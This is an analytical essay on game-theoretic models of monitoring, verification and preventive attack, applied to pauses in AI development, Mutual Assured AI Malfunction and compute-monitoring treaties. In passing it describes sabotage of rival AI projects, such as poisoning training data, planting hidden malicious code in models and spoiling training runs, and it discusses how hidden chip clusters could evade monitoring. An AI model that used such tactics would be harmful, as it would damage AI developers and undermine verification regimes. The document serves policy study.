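A government that puts its chance of finding a secret plant at 20 per cent also has to specify the period that estimate covers. Inspectors with a 20 per cent chance of finding the plant in any one year would almost certainly find it within twenty years, but that doesn't help if B needs only one year to finish the weapon.

To include the deadline, suppose that once a violation begins, A discovers evidence of it at a constant average rate of m findings a month. If a response still helps for w months, the chance of at least one finding in that time is

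d = 1 − e^(−mw)

where e is about 2.718. At one finding every ten months on average (m = 0.1), d is 70 per cent for a 12-month window, 45 per cent for six months and 26 per cent for three. To reach a chosen detection probability, A needs a rate of m = −ln(1 − d)/w, so halving the window doubles the required rate. The threshold of 0.8 in the two-period example requires a finding every seven and a half months on average if w is 12, and about twice as often if w is 6.

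The time A needs to act shortens the window in which detection is useful. If B needs 12 months to finish and A needs three to prepare its response, w is 9 and d falls from 70 to 59 per cent. The loss may be greater in practice, because a secret programme usually leaves more traces as it grows, so A would be most likely to detect it in the last three months, when it is too late to prepare a response.

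A constant rate also implies that A will eventually find any violation, which is false if B has put its programme somewhere A never looks. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, d cannot exceed 50 per cent, however long the window is.

### Watching a programme until it seems close to success

A can wait without an agreement. It can assume that B is building the weapon, watch B's progress, and attack only when the weapon seems close to completion. Bas and Coe model this in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016).

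B's programme has two stages. In each period, B has a chance ε of mastering the first stage. Once it has, it has a chance λ of mastering the second and getting the weapon, and it can master both in one period. A always knows when B has finished the weapon. Before then, A learns which stage B has reached with probability σ and otherwise learns nothing.

If A learns that B is in the second stage, it may attack at once, depending on how much the weapon would reduce A's chance of winning a war and how soon it is likely to arrive. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of winning now and 55 per cent once B has the weapon, war costs A 5 per cent of the prize and B 1 per cent, and both states value next year's payoffs at 90 per cent of this year's. Under the model's condition, A should then attack if B has more than about a 6 per cent chance of finishing the weapon in the coming year.

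More often A has no recent news. Here A assumes that B has a programme, so it treats each silent period as more time in which B could have made progress. In Debs and Monteiro's game, silence made A less suspicious because A was looking for signs that a programme existed. If ε is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, A puts the probability that B has reached the second stage at 28 per cent after one silent period, 60 per cent after three and 94 per cent after ten. A may eventually attack on the basis of this estimate alone.

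If the second stage is easier, A may never become that suspicious. With λ at 0.5, the estimate levels off at 43 per cent, because if B had mastered the first stage, it would probably have finished the weapon by now.

The same policy of watching can therefore end in several ways, depending on luck. B may finish before A expects it, as the Soviet Union did in 1949. A may also attack a programme that is still in the first stage. Bas and Coe call this a "mistaken" war too, although A is wrong only about how close B is to the weapon, not about whether B wants it. News that B has made little progress can also end a crisis. *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, an earlier version by Coe and Bas, suggests that this happened in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war with Iraq until inspectors found that its programmes were still rudimentary.

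Reassuring reports can help B, however, because each report that B is still in the first stage gives it another try. Suppose A attacks after a single silent period, with ε at 0.3 and λ at 0.1 as before. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 then increases B's chance of eventually getting the weapon from 3.2 to 4.6 per cent. If A never attacks on silence alone, the same increase in σ lowers B's chance from 53 to 18 per cent, because A is more likely to catch B in the second stage. A's patience is fixed in both cases. In the full model, better monitoring usually makes A willing to wait longer, and mistaken wars become rarer.

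Bas and Coe tested the theory on 22 episodes in which states pursued nuclear weapons. They counted a programme as near success if American intelligence thought it might produce a weapon within four years. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) summarises the peacetime results. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 per cent of cases when a programme seemed near success and 1.9 per cent when it did not. States were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. The summary mentions 219 cases, which are probably individual years within the episodes.

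Percentages this small can reflect only a few attacks, so the coding of each one matters. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The Bas and Coe appendix codes both programmes as far from success before the strikes, because neither country had completed a suitable reactor. The earlier version of the paper had used the same strikes as examples of attacks on programmes that had reached the second stage. If the later coding is right, the two strikes count against the prediction. Israel may have wanted to strike before the reactors started working, which would have given it a deadline even though a bomb was still years away.

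The difference in how often governments considered attacking is stronger evidence for the theory, but some of the causation may run the other way, because a government that already wants a war has reason to describe the weapon as nearly finished. The estimates are also American, even where the likely attacker was Israel.

Watching a programme until it is advanced before acting also affects bargaining. In later work, Bas and Coe find that a deal is most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. A late deal is easier to enforce because A would respond to a breach with immediate conflict, not just sanctions, but A must offer B more. If B expects a generous late offer, it will refuse an early one and keep building.

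### A pause in AI development

In Bas and Coe's model, B gets closer to a weapon because it is working on one. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, finds that an agreement can also become more fragile while both sides comply with it. The paper models a pause in developing the most capable AI systems. One test case is Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause this development from 2035 to 2040.

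In the model, state A leads state B by six months. Under the agreement, both stop making their systems more capable but continue safety research. Each pays in advance for monitoring, then chooses whether to comply or develop in secret. A state that catches the other in time can resume development or keep waiting, but it never attacks.

Each state can end up in one of four positions:

| Outcome | Payoff before monitoring costs |
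|---|---|
| It develops in secret and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other develops | 0.6 |

To get these values, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each state and that strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither develops, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and a race 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and describes the other inputs as illustrative.

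Without monitoring, each state does better by developing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the pause.

Monitoring can change this only if a state that discovers cheating would respond. In the example, resuming development recovers a share of strategic control worth 1.2, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. It also adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in danger to the state's survival. The threat to resume is credible because the gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined 0.8.

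### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both states accept

A state that cheats gains 0.7 if it escapes detection (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if the other catches it in time (1.0 instead of 2.5). Cheating stops being worthwhile when the detection probability reaches

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32

The same calculation gave a required detection probability of 0.8 in the two-period example based on Debs and Monteiro's game, where B lost only the cost of its weapon when A caught it. Here B loses a valuable agreement, so a much lower probability is enough.

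With a 12-month response window, a 32 per cent chance of detection requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. The monitoring still deters even though the average wait for a finding is more than twice as long as the window.

The rate of findings also has an upper limit, because neither state will accept monitoring that costs it more than it gains from the agreement. Each state gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. In the example, a rate of one finding a month would cost each state 27, so they will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The rate needed for deterrence is below this limit as long as the window is at least 6.9 months.

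### Deterring a violation and being sure that none succeeds

At a detection probability of 32 per cent, B has no reason to cheat if its payoffs are as assumed. If it cheats anyway, it succeeds 68 per cent of the time. The IAEA's two purposes for verification, deterring violators and assuring everyone else, can therefore require very different amounts of monitoring.

Suppose A wants a 90 per cent chance that any attempted breakout fails. With a 12-month window, monitoring must produce about 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. Monitoring at that rate would cost each state 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. The most monitoring the two states would pay for gives a detection probability of 49 per cent. To reach 90 per cent within the same budget, the unit cost of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to about 7.8.

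The amount of monitoring needed to deter B also depends on how much B values a successful breakout, which A can only estimate. If that value were 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a detection probability of 50 per cent, and monitoring designed for 32 per cent would leave B with a reason to cheat. The rate needed to make nine attempts in ten fail does not depend on this value.

For A, the chance of losing to a breakout is the chance that B tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has misjudged B and B will cheat, monitoring at the deterrence level leaves a 6.8 per cent chance of a successful breakout. The more expensive monitoring would reduce this to 1 per cent. A government that regards losing as the end of the state may find 6.8 per cent too high and reject an agreement that would have deterred its rival.

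### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's calibration, a follower (B) that starts six months behind a paused leader (A) takes 12 months to catch up, because 81 per cent of B's initial progress comes from methods that spread from A. As the gap closes, B has less to learn from A and must rely on its own slower research.

During the pause, both states keep adding compute. The model assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. If B starts cheating two years into the pause, it has four times the research capacity it had at the start, while A's best system is no further ahead. B's catch-up time has fallen to 5.74 months, a drop of about half rather than three-quarters, because the extra compute speeds up B's own research but not the spread of A's methods.

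The required detection probability stays at 32 per cent throughout. The monitoring needed to achieve it increases:

| Months into the pause | B's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter B | d if the rate stays at 0.032 | Value of the pause after paying for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 32% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 28% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 24% | 1.30 |
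| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 20% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 17% | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement can hold until month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.9 months. Neither side has cheated by then, and A's visible lead has not changed.

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the agreement can hold through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. After that, the pause is scheduled to end before B could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot hold even at the start. The last date on which it can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if the response time is two months, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

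The states can also make the agreement more valuable by verifying that B does as much safety research as A, which lowers the risk of catastrophe during the pause. Gan estimates that this would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because both states would have more to lose by cheating and would pay more for monitoring.

If a treaty set one fixed deadline for detection, that deadline would become too late as the window shrank. A one-year deadline is just short enough on the first day of the pause. But if B starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline even though B overtook A's paused system more than a month earlier. The treaty would have to either shorten the deadline as compute grew or stop compute from growing, which would keep the window from shrinking. Gan's model takes compute growth as given and does not estimate what stopping it would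 cost.

### How far the dates can be trusted

The closer the two states are, the harder an agreement becomes. If B had as much compute as A, was still six months behind and relied only on its own research, it would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than either state would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

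When states have equally capable systems, the first to cheat takes the lead immediately. How long an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. The agreement can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can't hold at all if six months' worth is enough.

The main example also treats B as having won as soon as it passes A's paused system, which Gan acknowledges is a strong assumption. In the simulation, if B cheats from the first day and A waits the full 36 months, B overtakes A's paused system, but A restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only reaching that goal first mattered, B's breakout would fail. The 6.9-month minimum window makes sense only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for example because B could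 use it to coerce A before A restarted.

An agreement of this kind can hold only if a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding, but not so dangerous that neither state would resume development. The risk of catastrophe in a race is 40 per cent in the payoff table but 80 per cent in the simulation that supplies the catch-up times. With the simulation's risks, A would rather let B win than join a race, so A's threat to resume development is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters B. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 per cent risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding the race is worth so little that neither state will pay for adequate monitoring beyond month 0.1.

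Several of the model's other simplifications favour the agreement. It treats every finding as true and public, so there are no false alarms. Its cost of monitoring leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn. Even when the monitoring is good enough, the two states will still race if each expects the other to. But the model covers one round of decisions at a time, and the prospect of renewing the agreement repeatedly could make both states more willing to keep it.

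If B's hidden capacity grows while the agreement limits only what B does with it, A has less and less time to respond. This general result is more reliable than the dates. Month 18.9 depends on a monitoring cost and national values that nobody has measured, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast for Plan A's five-year pause.

### Adding the option to attack

Gan's model cannot show when A would attack, because A's only response is to resume development. The rest of this calculation goes beyond Gan's model by giving A the option to attack, with a payoff of 2.0. This invented figure makes attacking worse for A than a successful pause but better than a race.

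In the simple rule with a fixed risk of cheating, C is then 2.5, W is 2.0, R is 1.0 and L is 0.6. With detection at 32 per cent, A attacks if it thinks the probability that B will cheat is above

q = (2.5 − 2.0)/(2.5 − 0.32 × 1.0 − 0.68 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28

So monitoring that is good enough to deter B in Gan's game does not stop A from attacking if A thinks there is more than about a 28 per cent chance that B will cheat anyway. A might think so if it was unsure how much B wanted a breakout, or if it thought B was overconfident about hiding one.

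Better detection here raises the threshold only from 26 per cent with no monitoring to 33 per cent with perfect monitoring, because a race is only slightly better for A than losing to a breakout. If A could instead respond to a discovery with an attack still worth 2.0, the threshold would be 34 per cent at the same level of detection and 78 per cent if d were 0.9.

The value of the attack matters more. If that value is 1.5, A would attack only if it thought cheating was more than 56 per cent likely, and the threshold rises to 85 per cent if the value is 1.0.

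These thresholds assume that A has already paid for the monitoring. Before it pays, the agreement is worth only 1.64 to A even if B is certain to comply, so A would not sign if attacking were worth 2.0. In that case, A gains only 0.5 from a pause that B keeps, and it would agree to one only if the cost of monitoring fell from 27 to below about 15.7.

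## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

The last example used an invented value for an attack. A real government would have to estimate that value, as well as how much it would lose if a rival built very advanced AI first and whether it could still do anything useful if it found out late. Nobody has measured any of these. Researchers have mostly published judgements about them, along with a few formal results that depend heavily on their assumptions.

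### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that great powers would attack a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it could dictate terms to its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everyone if it didn't. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have reason not to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

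Under MAIM, A threatens a preventive attack on B's project, whereas the Cold War threat was to retaliate after an attack. A watches the project, much as the observer does in Bas and Coe's model, and attacks only when the project looks dangerous.

A would probably start with covert sabotage, without explosives. An insider could tamper with the training data, or hackers could spoil a training run. Training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so B might mistake the damage for bad luck. If that failed, A could openly attack the power supply or the cooling, and then use missiles, though *Superintelligence Strategy* says missiles would probably be unnecessary. B could bury its data centres, but building underground can take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in.

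"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI superpowers. This is a judgement about how easily spies and hackers can reach a rival's project and how governments would react to what they found, not a result derived from a model.

Debs and Monteiro's two-period game gives some idea of how much detection MAIM would need. The threshold was 0.8 for a weapon that cost B 9 and gained it 45. If superintelligence were worth ten times as much to B, the threshold would stay at 0.8 if the project's cost also rose tenfold, but would be 0.98 if the cost stayed the same. To bring it back to 0.8, an attack would have to inflict a loss of about 100 on B beyond the lost project, which is as much as the whole prize that the two states divide each year. The case for MAIM rests on the belief that superintelligence would be decisive,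 but a gain that large also means that A has to catch almost every attempt, unless the project is very expensive or the attack very damaging.

### What a state would lose by coming second

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two kinds of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", B could overpower A in most other ways but would still have to fear A's nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", B could defeat those weapons too, for example by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher. Only a strategic monopoly would leave A with nothing, which is the case in the main example of the simple rule, where L is zero.

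Fearon doubts that the second is achievable. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that B would need either a first strike that destroyed A's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence. For the first strike, B would have to find A's submarines, bombers, truck-mounted missiles and hidden stockpiles all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and B could not rehearse them under real conditions, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate B's chances.

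A could also make B's task harder by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks or choosing its targets at random. If B's missile defence became perfect, A could smuggle small nuclear devices into B's territory in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection a modest arsenal gives. It has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion.

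To see how this affects A's decision, suppose A gets 0 if B's AI proves decisive and 50 if it does not, because in the second case A would be safe but poorer and weaker than under the agreement. The other values are the same as in the main example (W = 40, C = 60 and R = 40).

| Chance that B's AI would be decisive | Value to A of an undetected breakout (L) | A attacks without monitoring if q is above | d* if q is 0.8 |
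|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 33% | 0.875 |
| 70% | 15 | 44% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 57% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 35 | 80% | 0 |
| 20% or less | 40 or more | no value: waiting is at least as good | none |

An official who puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 70 per cent needs monitoring that catches four in five violations to justify waiting, while one who puts it at 30 per cent can wait without any monitoring.

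Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also say it is not at all clear that a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which they define as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. The sceptics have the stronger argument about conquest, because B has to defeat every one of A's options and A needs only one to work.

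Fearon accepts, however, that AI could weaken A's forces as they are now arranged, and that A's efforts to restore them could themselves be dangerous. B might also win fights over territory that neither side would risk a nuclear war to hold. Fearon's argument does not cover loss of control, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. There is no reason to think that a nuclear arsenal, which can deter a government, would also deter a system that no government controlled.

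A's leaders may also believe in a decisive advantage that does not exist. Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about the technology matters more for stability than what it can do. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will produce superintelligence, so China might come to this belief late or not at all.

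### What an attack would achieve, and at what price

Bombing a data centre destroys chips but not what B's researchers know, so B can start again. Delaney counts an attack as a success if it delays American development by at least six months. By Debs and Monteiro's rule for a very patient attacker, a war in which A loses 60 and delays B by one six-month period can be worthwhile only if B's AI would cause A to lose more than 30 in every later six-month period. Sabotage in which A loses only 2 has to prevent a loss of just over 1 in each period. Sabotage can therefore make sense against a much smaller threat than war can, although A would have to keep repeating it.

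How long the delay lasts depends on where B keeps its computing power. It is currently concentrated in a few large sites, which makes it fairly easy to damage. B could respond by spreading training across many sites, or by moving it underground despite the cost. Delaney also mentions two attacks with more lasting effects. A could plant hidden malicious code in B's models, or merely claim to have done so, which might stop B from trusting them for military work. The more extreme attack would be to set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could wreck B's electricity grid and electronics and set its AI development back by years.

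Retaliation is the main reason to doubt that A would attack. On the earlier values, an attack is worth 40 to A without nuclear retaliation and −1,000 with it. If A has no monitoring and is 80 per cent sure that B will try for superintelligence, and B's success would leave A with nothing, attacking is better than waiting only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 2.7 per cent. The limit falls to 0.8 per cent if B's AI has only an even chance of being decisive.

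Nuclear weapons thus favour waiting, because A's arsenal limits what B could do with its AI and B's arsenal makes attacking B dangerous. Anyone who expects A to attack has to believe that B's AI would later overcome A's arsenal, and that B would not retaliate with nuclear weapons for an attack on a data centre. Both may be true. A government might well decline to start a nuclear war over a damaged data centre, particularly if it could not prove who was responsible.

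Mueller explains that covert attacks are hard to deter because threats of punishment work badly when B cannot tell who was responsible. Better defences also have a limited deterrent effect, because an attack that has almost no downside is worth trying even if it will probably fail. B would have to protect laboratories, chip factories, power lines, software and staff, and A could attack whichever was weakest.

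If B protected all of these, a different danger could arise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once AI projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that those who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want the United States to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into its projects and disable them without missiles. But weak security would also let rivals steal the models, which would help them catch up.

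Mueller suggests that China's leaders might prefer to let the United States make the breakthroughs, then copy them and try to put them to better use. An attack would then only slow down the work they hoped to copy. Delaney raises the same possibility but adds that China has fewer chips, so a stolen model might not make it competitive. A state that can successfully copy its rival's work would be in a better position after the rival's breakout, so it has less reason to attack.

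### Whether A could see the danger in time

MAIM also requires A to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could observe the other well enough. The obvious things to watch are chips, data centres and the amount of computing they do, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which do not show up in photographs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less than its American competitors, and American officials said it surprised them.

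A could make either kind of error. It might see B stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a new design that put B far ahead. The more projects A watches, the more likely a false alarm becomes. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing the most capable models. If A watched twelve, and each gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of months, A would have about a 76 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the errors were independent.

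Spying to reduce these errors can create new problems. An agent who can see how far B has got can often steal the work too, so B will treat any spy as a thief and hide more. Each side may also come to fear that the other has misread it and is about to attack, which gives both a reason to attack first. This motive would be pre-emptive in the strict sense, and would add to the preventive one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this objection. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they say that a flaw in a phone's software or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives A leverage to demand inspections instead of relying on spies. They suggest that AI systems might later do the inspecting and report only whether a site was building a dangerous model, which would avoid the leak of military secrets that worried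 Coe and Vaynman. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this idea speculative, and AI Frontiers replies that the tools may not exist until after the dangerous stage.

A related criticism is that no clear event marks the point at which B has gone too far. B could expand its training runs gradually and never give A an obvious reason to act. Delaney, drawing partly on a later reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja, gives two answers. An uncertain threat can still deter, as when Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down. A can also start with minor sabotage, which shows B where the limit lies and leaves time to negotiate. These are good answers to the problem of vague limits, but they do not help if A fails to notice the breakthrough.

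Detection helps A only if it comes while a response would still work. Suppose A's monitoring turns up evidence once every three months on average. If A has six months to respond, it has an 86 per cent chance of finding out in time, but if it has two weeks, the chance is only 15 per cent. AI Frontiers treats a transition to superintelligence lasting days or even minutes as a serious possibility, and in that case A's response would come too late. Gan's 32 per cent would not apply in that case either, because it assumes that a state that discovers cheating in time can rejoin the race.

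Delaney thinks months or years are more likely, because AI has so far improved fairly steadily. He also points out that if progress is slow enough, A can keep up and B never gets a decisive lead. A would therefore have both a motive and an opportunity for a preventive attack only if B's lead grew quickly enough to frighten A but slowly enough for A to act.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps and Brundage disagree about what speed means for policy. Kreps believes the long period of uncertainty before such AI arrives is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies in effect that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. If he is right, it is hard to see why the competitors would also become more open with each other.

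### One estimate of the whole chain

Delaney has put numbers on the argument for MAIM, taking the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker:

- He gives about 70 per cent to the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.
- If so, he gives about 60 per cent to China attacking and delaying American development by at least six months.
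- If that happens too, he gives about 60 per cent to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war.

Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as a deterrent. They also imply a 42 per cent chance of effective attacks and a 17 per cent chance that the United States would carry on regardless, which is the most dangerous result. The attacks range from hacking to nuclear strikes, and he thinks the milder ones are much more likely, so the implied chance of a missile strike is far below 42 per cent.

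These estimates are one analyst's opinions, and so is the figure he gets by multiplying them. He acknowledges that the steps also affect one another. If China expected the United States to fight back, it would be less likely to attack, and if the United States expected an attack, it might not race openly. Other specialists would choose very different numbers. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of published views on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and the work of Burdette and his colleagues at the low end.

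### How the leader could reassure its rivals

B could also reduce A's motive to attack by convincing A that B would not misuse a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call this restraint. They have the United States in mind as the leader, and they use "trampling" for what its rivals fear, a threat to their survival as states.

The difficulty is an extreme form of the commitment problem. States usually keep their promises because they would suffer for breaking them, but a state that dominated all the others might no longer care about its reputation or need their trade. The government that made the promise might also have left office, or changed its mind once it had the power.

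Patell and Guest use a simple game to examine several kinds of signal. B, which may be restrained or aggressive, sends a signal, and A then decides whether to attack. If A does not attack, B gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against A. In the first case, B promises not to use the advantage against A and stakes something it will lose if it breaks the promise. The promise holds if the stake is at least as large as what an aggressive B would gain by breaking it. If that gain is 500 and B stakes a reputation worth 50, A should not believe the promise. If the stake is 500 or more, A does not need to know which kind of state B is, because neither kind would break the promise.

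Suppose instead that B tries to show good faith by spending money at the start that it cannot recover. They prove that A learns nothing from this. An aggressive B has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable, so it will spend just as much.

The derivation of these results assumes that B is certain to get a decisive advantage. If A is unsure of this, B needs to do less to dissuade A from attacking. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that such an advantage is possible, an even chance that B will get it if it is, and an even chance that B would then trample A. The risk of A being trampled is 12.5 per cent. If an attack would be a tenth as bad for A as being trampled, A should attack. If B's assurances halve the last of the three chances, the risk falls to about 6 per cent and A should wait, even though it still thinks B might be lying.

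Patell and Guest suggest modest measures for the near future. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave, and give Congress more say over the first use of force. They expect no single measure to be enough, and some could backfire. For instance, new rules for secret weapons programmes might lead rivals to suspect that a new weapon was on the way.

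Their stronger proposals are speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that cannot fire until an enemy has attacked. A would then have to check that B had no other chips or weapons in hiding, so a promise of restraint can need as much monitoring as a promise not to build the AI. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would still bind it afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. With realistic uncertainty, however, A needs only enough trust to make attacking the worse option.

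### Deploying first out of fear

A state that fears coming second can also rush to finish its own system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region", in which each side deploys a system even though it expects to lose by doing so. In the model, a badly designed system harms both states equally, whichever deployed it.

Suppose deployment costs 10 and the system has an even chance of being safe. If it is safe, the state that deploys it wins a prize worth 500 and its rival gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each state loses 1,000. A state that deploys can expect 250 − 500 − 10 = −260. If it holds back and its rival deploys, it can expect −500, because it faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. It therefore deploys, although both states would be better off if neither did, since each would then get 0.

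The expected loss of 500 from a catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. A state prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment is worth the risk in its own right only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. The suicide region is the range between these two values. If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000 instead of 1,000, the lower limit would stay at 20 and the upper limit would rise to 2,020, so greater danger widens the region without making states less willing to go first.

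This follows from the algebra, but only because the comparison assumes that the rival will deploy. If A is instead unsure whether B will deploy, and both states get 0 if neither does, then with the same numbers A should deploy only if it thinks B is more than 52 per cent likely to do so. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000, the figure is 76 per cent. The danger therefore does discourage A, as long as there is a reasonable chance that B will hold back. The paper cites a game by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. It says that their game describes the choice before a race begins, whereas its own describes a race already under way.

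Verification can change A's estimate of what B will do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that if A can confirm that B is years from a working system, A can spend more time on safety. Late in the race, the same monitoring could do harm, because a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. The paper argues for both effects in words but does not derive them from its equations. A state too far behind to deploy anything could only accept second place or attack, and the model does not include attack as an option.

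The paper proposes sharing the prize to prevent the late rush. If the loser received half, neither state would gain by going first. In the example, the loser's share would have to be about 49.5 per cent before the two states waited until deployment was worth the risk to them jointly. Fearon disputes the model's assumption that the loser gets nothing, since a state that keeps a working nuclear arsenal keeps a lot. But an agreement to share the prize would bind the winner only after it had won, so it would need the same kind of guarantee that Patell and Guest find so hard to design.

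## What monitoring of compute and training runs could detect

An agreement not to build superintelligence would not have to bind a winner, because each state could check on the other before either had won the race to build it. Most proposals for verification focus on hardware, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of companies. Inspectors could track these chips far more easily than ideas for better algorithms.

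Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). They divide enforcement into three tasks: making known data centres follow the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to known data centres, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, yet the proposals cover it in less depth than the monitoring of known sites. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible, not law, commerce or sovereignty.

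### Where the limit would lie

How hard these tasks are depends on how small a violation the monitoring has to catch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the strictest proposal, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

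These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have broken the ban. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Two of the other proposals would ban runs only above 10²⁷ FLOP.

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves half of that in practice, clusters of different sizes would reach the two limits in these times:

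| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 7.6 months | over 600 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | under 6 hours | 7.6 months |

A mainly has to find sites that use as much electricity as a town to enforce the higher limit, but enforcing the lower one means finding a cluster that fits in a shipping container.

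### Keeping known data centres to the rules

In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, every AI chip sits in a registered data centre and inspectors can reach it at any time. Cameras watch for tampering, while external instruments measure how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange. These measurements can help distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly.

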